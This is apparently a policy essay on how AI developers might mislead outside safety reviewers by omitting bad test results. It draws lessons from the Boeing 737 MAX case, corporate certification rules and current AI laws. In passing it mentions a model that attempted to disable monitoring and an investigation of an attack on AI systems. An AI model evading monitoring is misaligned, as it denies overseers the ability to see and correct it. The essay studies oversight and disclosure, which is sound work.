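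Boeing originally meant its MCAS software to work only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds. A group at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide how much training pilots needed for the new plane. It had agreed to leave MCAS out of its training report because it believed pilots would almost never encounter it. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane, saw MCAS operate at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to the US Justice Department, he didn't correct the group's mistake, and in January 2017 he reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from the report. The final report and the pilots' manuals left it out.

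Boeing also had money at stake. If the FAA had required training in a simulator instead of on a computer, Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane.

Leaving out the change to MCAS was a material omission, because the training group would at least have asked about it. But Forkner's first description of MCAS seems to have been honest. It became misleading when he learned more, so a duty to be truthful when speaking isn't enough. A developer that tells a reviewer in March that its model has never tried to disable monitoring should have to update the reviewer if it finds an attempt in April.

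### The settlement and the acquittal

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. Only about a tenth of this was a criminal fine. Most of the rest compensated airlines, and $500 million went to the families of people who had died. Boeing accepted responsibility for what the Justice Department called "misleading statements, half-truths, and omissions" by two of its technical pilots. Prosecutors agreed that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct, a conclusion that many of the families rejected.

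Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged over the matter. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him how MCAS had changed. In March 2022 a jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud, although Boeing had paid billions over the same events. The jury had to decide whether he had schemed to cheat Boeing's customers out of money, so its verdict doesn't show that the FAA received a full account.

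Others paid without a finding of fraud. In September 2022 Boeing and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, settled civil charges that they had misled investors. After the first crash Boeing had published a statement that picked out the parts of an Indonesian report pointing to pilot error and poor maintenance, but didn't mention that Boeing's own review had identified MCAS as a safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. Shareholders also sued the directors, alleging that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular way of hearing about it. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

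The FAA had to explain itself to Congress, where a House committee criticised both its oversight and Boeing's concealment. The criminal case against Boeing lasted much longer. Prosecutors said in 2024 that the company had broken the terms of its settlement, and a judge rejected a plea deal later that year. In November 2025 the judge reluctantly dismissed the charge after the Justice Department reached another agreement with Boeing.

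### When nobody knows the whole story

According to the 2021 settlement, other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials, who were judging whether the plane was safe to fly, that MCAS now worked at low speeds. People in both organisations therefore knew about the change, but the information didn't reach the officials who needed it to decide how pilots should be trained.

Need-to-know rules could easily have the same effect at an AI developer, so the company could mislead a reviewer without anyone there deciding to.

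US courts sometimes deal with this by combining employees' knowledge. In 1987 an appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals, after the trial judge had told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Courts have been more reluctant to combine knowledge to prove an intention to deceive, which seems right, since two people who each know half of something may not intend to deceive anyone. But without combined knowledge, a law that punishes only knowing deception rewards a company for keeping its teams from sharing information. A better test would be whether the company took reasonable care to make its report complete. A developer that never checked the draft with its engineers would fail this test, regardless of what any employee knew.

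*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio to explain how US courts judge reasonable care. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found the owner negligent, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't excuse an incomplete list of tests just by showing that its rivals' lists were incomplete too. Comparing the cost of the precaution with the possible loss would favour a reviewer, because keeping such a list costs little.

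### When a favourable review is worse than none

A favourable review based on partial evidence could do more harm than having no review. The argument has four premises:

1. People rely on the review when they decide what to do.
2. They can't discount it properly, because they don't know what the reviewer didn't see.
3. They relax other checks that they would otherwise have made.
4. The harm from relaxing those checks is greater than the benefit of whatever the review found.

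The 737 MAX fits these premises fairly well. Airlines relied on the FAA's training report, and they couldn't allow for a change they had never heard of. Regulators in other countries had also relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the plane. After the crashes, several insisted on reviewing the plane themselves.

An outside review based on selected evidence can lead a regulator to miss more dangerous models if she relies on it instead of her own tests. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and the regulator's tests catch 60 per cent of the dangerous ones. Without any outside review, she catches 12 and misses eight. Now suppose an outside reviewer who sees only evidence selected by developers catches five of the 20. The other 95 models pass, including 15 dangerous ones. If the regulator stops testing models that have passed, she misses all 15. If she still tests all of them and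 catches 60 per cent of the dangerous ones, she misses only six. In this example, the review does harm only if she tests fewer than about 78 per cent of the models that passed.

If she knew how weak the review was, she would have little reason to relax, because a model that passes still has about a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous, down from 20 per cent before the review. But if she wrongly believes that the reviewer catches 19 dangerous models out of 20, she will put that chance at about 1 per cent. The second premise is therefore the most important one. A partial review is much less dangerous when its omissions are clearly stated than when it looks complete.

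One objection is that the argument compares the review with the wrong alternative. Without an outside review, most people would read the developer's system card, which also rests on evidence the company chose, rather than become more suspicious or run their own tests. So even a weak review may be an improvement. This objection is strong for ordinary readers, who have few checks of their own to relax, but weaker for a regulator who might otherwise have sent inspectors.

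Another objection is that reviews can uncover missing evidence as well as inform readers. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack began with a small fraction of the relevant transcripts, and the investigators' questions led OpenAI to find many more. If the investigators had waited for complete evidence, they might never have started. A reviewer can accept this and still decline to publish a favourable conclusion until she has seen enough evidence.

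Reviewers could also state the limits of their evidence, as METR did. This helps experts, but busy readers tend to remember the conclusion and forget the limits. Putting the limits in the conclusion itself works better, because "the model stayed below the limit in the four settings we saw" is harder to quote misleadingly than "the model stayed below the limit".

The argument is most convincing when a favourable review officially replaces another check. A government that approved any model with a clean audit, or excused audited companies from inspection, would make the third premise true by law. Such a government would need to be far more confident that auditors see everything than a government that used audits as one source among several.

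Even a review of complete evidence can become misleading later. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can go out of date within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them no longer hold. Without an expiry rule, a developer could truthfully cite a favourable audit of a model it had since changed.

### What the laws forbid

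The main laws and the federal bill differ in what they punish and how much a company could have to pay.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it forbids or requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
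| California's SB 53 | In force | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Similar false or misleading statements; failing to have an annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act | A bill before Congress | Knowingly creating a false impression in a public model report; material omissions in a reply to an assessment | $1 million per violation for each day it continues |

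The EU has by far the largest fines. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. The European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model and can fine a company that answers incorrectly, whether through negligence or on purpose. Lawyers may answer on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete.

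The Commission has used a similar power before. During its 2014 review of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, Facebook said it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission later found that Facebook's staff had known at the time that this was possible, and in 2017 it fined the company €110 million. But it didn't withdraw its approval of the purchase. A developer might treat such a fine as a cost of a release, so regulators should also reopen any decision that relied on the misleading answer.

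California's rule against misleading statements, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk from its models and how it manages that risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies that rule and also forbids a large developer to mislead anyone about whether it follows its own safety framework. Both states exempt a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed a careless report could therefore still have broken the law.

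The penalties are small for companies of this size. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Illinois and New York allow up to $3 million for later violations, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

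People harmed by a misleading report will find these laws hard to use. Only the state attorney general can seek the civil penalties. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, while California does not. Someone could still try to sue under ordinary negligence law, but would have to show that the omission led to the harm.

California's 2026 rules on AI auditors may give readers more reason to trust an auditor's independence, but they don't require a developer to hire an auditor or to give her complete results.

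The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of federal review. A large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework, much as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough. Those companies could therefore no longer satisfy their reviewers just by following weak rules of their own.

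Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the bill, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, describes it as the core of a broader AI bill without the parts on the workforce and research. One sponsor was still rewriting it in late autumn, so the final wording could differ considerably from the version described here.

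### Omissions nobody asked about

US securities law distinguishes between silence and a half-truth. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, but can sue when an omission makes a statement misleading. It compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert.

"Scores in four settings ranged from 12 to 31 per cent" is the second kind of statement. The California and Illinois laws probably cover it even if no one asked about a fifth setting, as long as it concerns catastrophic risk. A developer might argue that breaking into test networks falls well short of the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that define such a risk. But if the 40 per cent limit comes from the developer's safety framework, a misleading claim to have stayed below it would also be a claim about following the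 framework, and the rules for large developers cover those claims too.

These rules don't specify who must receive the statement, so they seem to cover what a developer tells an outside evaluator as well as what it publishes. It isn't clear how courts would read them. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false impressions is narrower, because it covers only the report a developer publishes with a new model.

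A developer can sometimes break these rules by staying silent. In Illinois, a large developer must publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with their results. A summary that left out an assessment with a bad result would be incomplete even if every sentence in it were true. But the duty doesn't cover an engineer's informal experiment on a danger that the framework never mentions. If the developer says nothing about that danger to anyone, it probably breaks none of these rules.

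The EU's fines for misleading answers have the same limit, because a regulator has to ask first. The AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation, which for the most capable models includes evaluation results. A regulator can therefore ask for all of it instead of guessing which test went badly. The best request would probably be for a list of every test the developer planned or ran on a given model. The Commission could then fine the developer for leaving a test off the list.

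Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed reviewer could see records, systems and staff "upon request", so she would again need to know what to ask for. After each assessment, the developer would have to reply with its plans for fixing any problems, and it could be fined for a material omission in its report to the government. These requirements would help only with problems the reviewer had found.

Lawmakers could fill much of this gap by borrowing a rule from financial auditing. Directors and officers of companies listed in the United States may not mislead the company's auditor, including by omitting a material fact she needs to keep their statements from misleading her. A similar rule for AI auditors would cover the report on four settings whether or not the auditor asked about others. It should also require the developer to correct its statements when it learns more, as Boeing should have done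 in 2016. The FRONTIER Act would require the reviewer to report within seven days that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate. This duty would make more sense for the developer, which will usually know first.

### Making an executive sign

In the United States, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company must personally certify its financial reports. Congress introduced this rule in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The executives declare that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. They also take responsibility for controls that bring important information to them, and confirm that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls. An executive who wilfully signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 20 years.

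The part about controls would be the most useful for AI. A certificate limited to what an executive knows would encourage her to know very little. If she also has to certify the system for reporting problems to her, she has a reason to ask each team leader to certify their own tests. The engineer who ran the fifth setting would then see the report before it went out, so someone would know both the score and what the company was telling the reviewer.

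A developer's certificate could be short. The chief executive would confirm that the attached list includes every test on the model that the company registered or ran for a safety decision, that each team leader has confirmed their part, and that she has passed on every objection raised. An honest executive could sign this without understanding every result, but would find it hard to sign if she knew one was missing.

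Certification isn't a guarantee. Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth was the first chief executive to stand trial for certifying false accounts. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. Signing can also become routine, with team leaders signing whatever arrives before a deadline. A company may also use a junior employee's signature to blame her for her superiors' decision. The most senior signatory should therefore bear more responsibility than the others.

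Under the Illinois act, the lead auditor certifies the audit's results. Under the FRONTIER Act, the reviewer would certify that her report "does not omit any material information". She can promise that she has left out nothing material that she found, but she can't know what the developer kept from her. Neither the Illinois act's audit provisions nor the FRONTIER Act's main reporting provisions require a developer's executive to certify that the reviewer received everything. The developer should have to certify that the evidence is complete, and the reviewer should have to certify what she concluded from it.

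### When the auditor misses something

An auditor who overlooked a warning in the files is at fault in a way that one deceived by the developer is not. The usual test, whether a competent auditor would have found the problem, is hard to apply to frontier AI because few accepted standards exist. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but an auditor who never asked for a list of tests could argue that asking for one was not yet a standard.

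The version of the Illinois bill that the General Assembly published before final passage lists fines for a developer that fails to obtain an audit or misleads the public, but none for a careless auditor. Although the developer can't make the auditor's fee depend on the findings, and neither may have a financial interest in the other, the developer still decides whether to hire the auditor again.

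The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed reviewers from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. A family that suffered a death or serious injury could sue, but only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence, and a reviewer who had followed the rules would be protected even from that suit. There is a decent case for this protection, because a catastrophe could cost far more than any auditing organisation owns, so full liability might drive careful auditors out of the market without compensating many victims. US nuclear law deals with a similar problem by capping the industry's liability at the amount of insurance available, as Kierans and colleagues explain.

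The bill would require the government to revoke a reviewer's licence if the risks of a model she had verified turned out not to be acceptably controlled. She could keep it only by showing that she had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The bill makes no exception for a reviewer whom the developer deceived, so she might be safe from a lawsuit but still lose her business because a company hid its fifth setting.

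This would give reviewers a strong reason to insist on complete records. It could also discourage them from reviewing the companies most likely to hide something, which most need review. Congress could add an exception for concealment that a competent reviewer wouldn't have discovered, provided the reviewer asked for the full list of tests and reported any refusal.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that inspects accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Such a body could check auditors' work before anything went wrong, whereas a court usually gets involved only after someone has been harmed. Brundage and colleagues would also protect auditors who follow established best practices from some legal claims. Virginia has asked officials to study whether a system of verification organisations would work, according to DLA Piper.

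### Keeping the evidence

Nobody can show that a developer left out a result if the result no longer exists. Illinois requires developers to keep the full audit report while a model is in use and for five years afterward, and to keep anything they remove from a published document for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also require the reviewer and the largest developers to keep each assessment's supporting materials for at least five years.

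These duties mostly preserve what the reviewer saw. A transcript from the fifth setting would not support a report that mentions only four, so a developer might not have to keep it. The duty to keep records should start when a test runs and cover every registered test, whether or not a reviewer asks for it. US criminal law already punishes destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, but prosecutors have to prove that intention. Under a fixed retention rule, they would only need to show that required records are missing.

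Record-keeping can protect a developer too. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that good documentation of a company's risk management could reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. A company that recorded a bad result, investigated it and told its reviewer has evidence of reasonable care. It is unclear whether AI developers would benefit as much, because courts and insurers have much less experience with them.

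### Whether heavy penalties discourage testing

Large fines for hiding bad results might persuade a developer not to look for them. Suppose a test has a 10 per cent chance of a bad result. Disclosing that result would cost the developer 50 in delays, and hiding it would carry a 20 per cent chance of being caught. Learning how the product behaves makes the test worth 3 to the developer. If the fine for hiding a result is 20, hiding costs 4 on average, so the developer will run the test and hide a bad result, at an expected cost of 0.4. If the fine is 500, hiding costs 100 on average, so the developer would disclose. But the test then has an expected cost of 5, more than it is worth, so the developer won't run it.

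The public loses less from this than it may seem, because it would never have seen the bad result under the smaller fine. But the company's engineers would have seen it and might have fixed the problem. This is one more reason to make the most important tests compulsory.

Once a fine is high enough that disclosure costs less, raising it further makes no difference to a developer that is sure it can comply. But vague rules can leave an honest developer unsure and afraid, since early results are uncertain and someone may later call a sensible summary misleading. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a LessWrong post, worried that companies would avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The good-faith exception should reduce this fear, and large developers cannot lawfully stay completely silent because they must publish summaries. Executives may still give fewer interviews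 about danger, which would be a loss, but reviewers need the test results more.

Lawmakers should keep the heaviest penalties for people who knowingly hide results, and use lighter ones for careless companies. The penalty reduction for companies that report their own incidents should also apply to a developer that promptly corrects its own omission. The correction must still reach everyone who relied on the first report, including any regulator who approved the model because of it.
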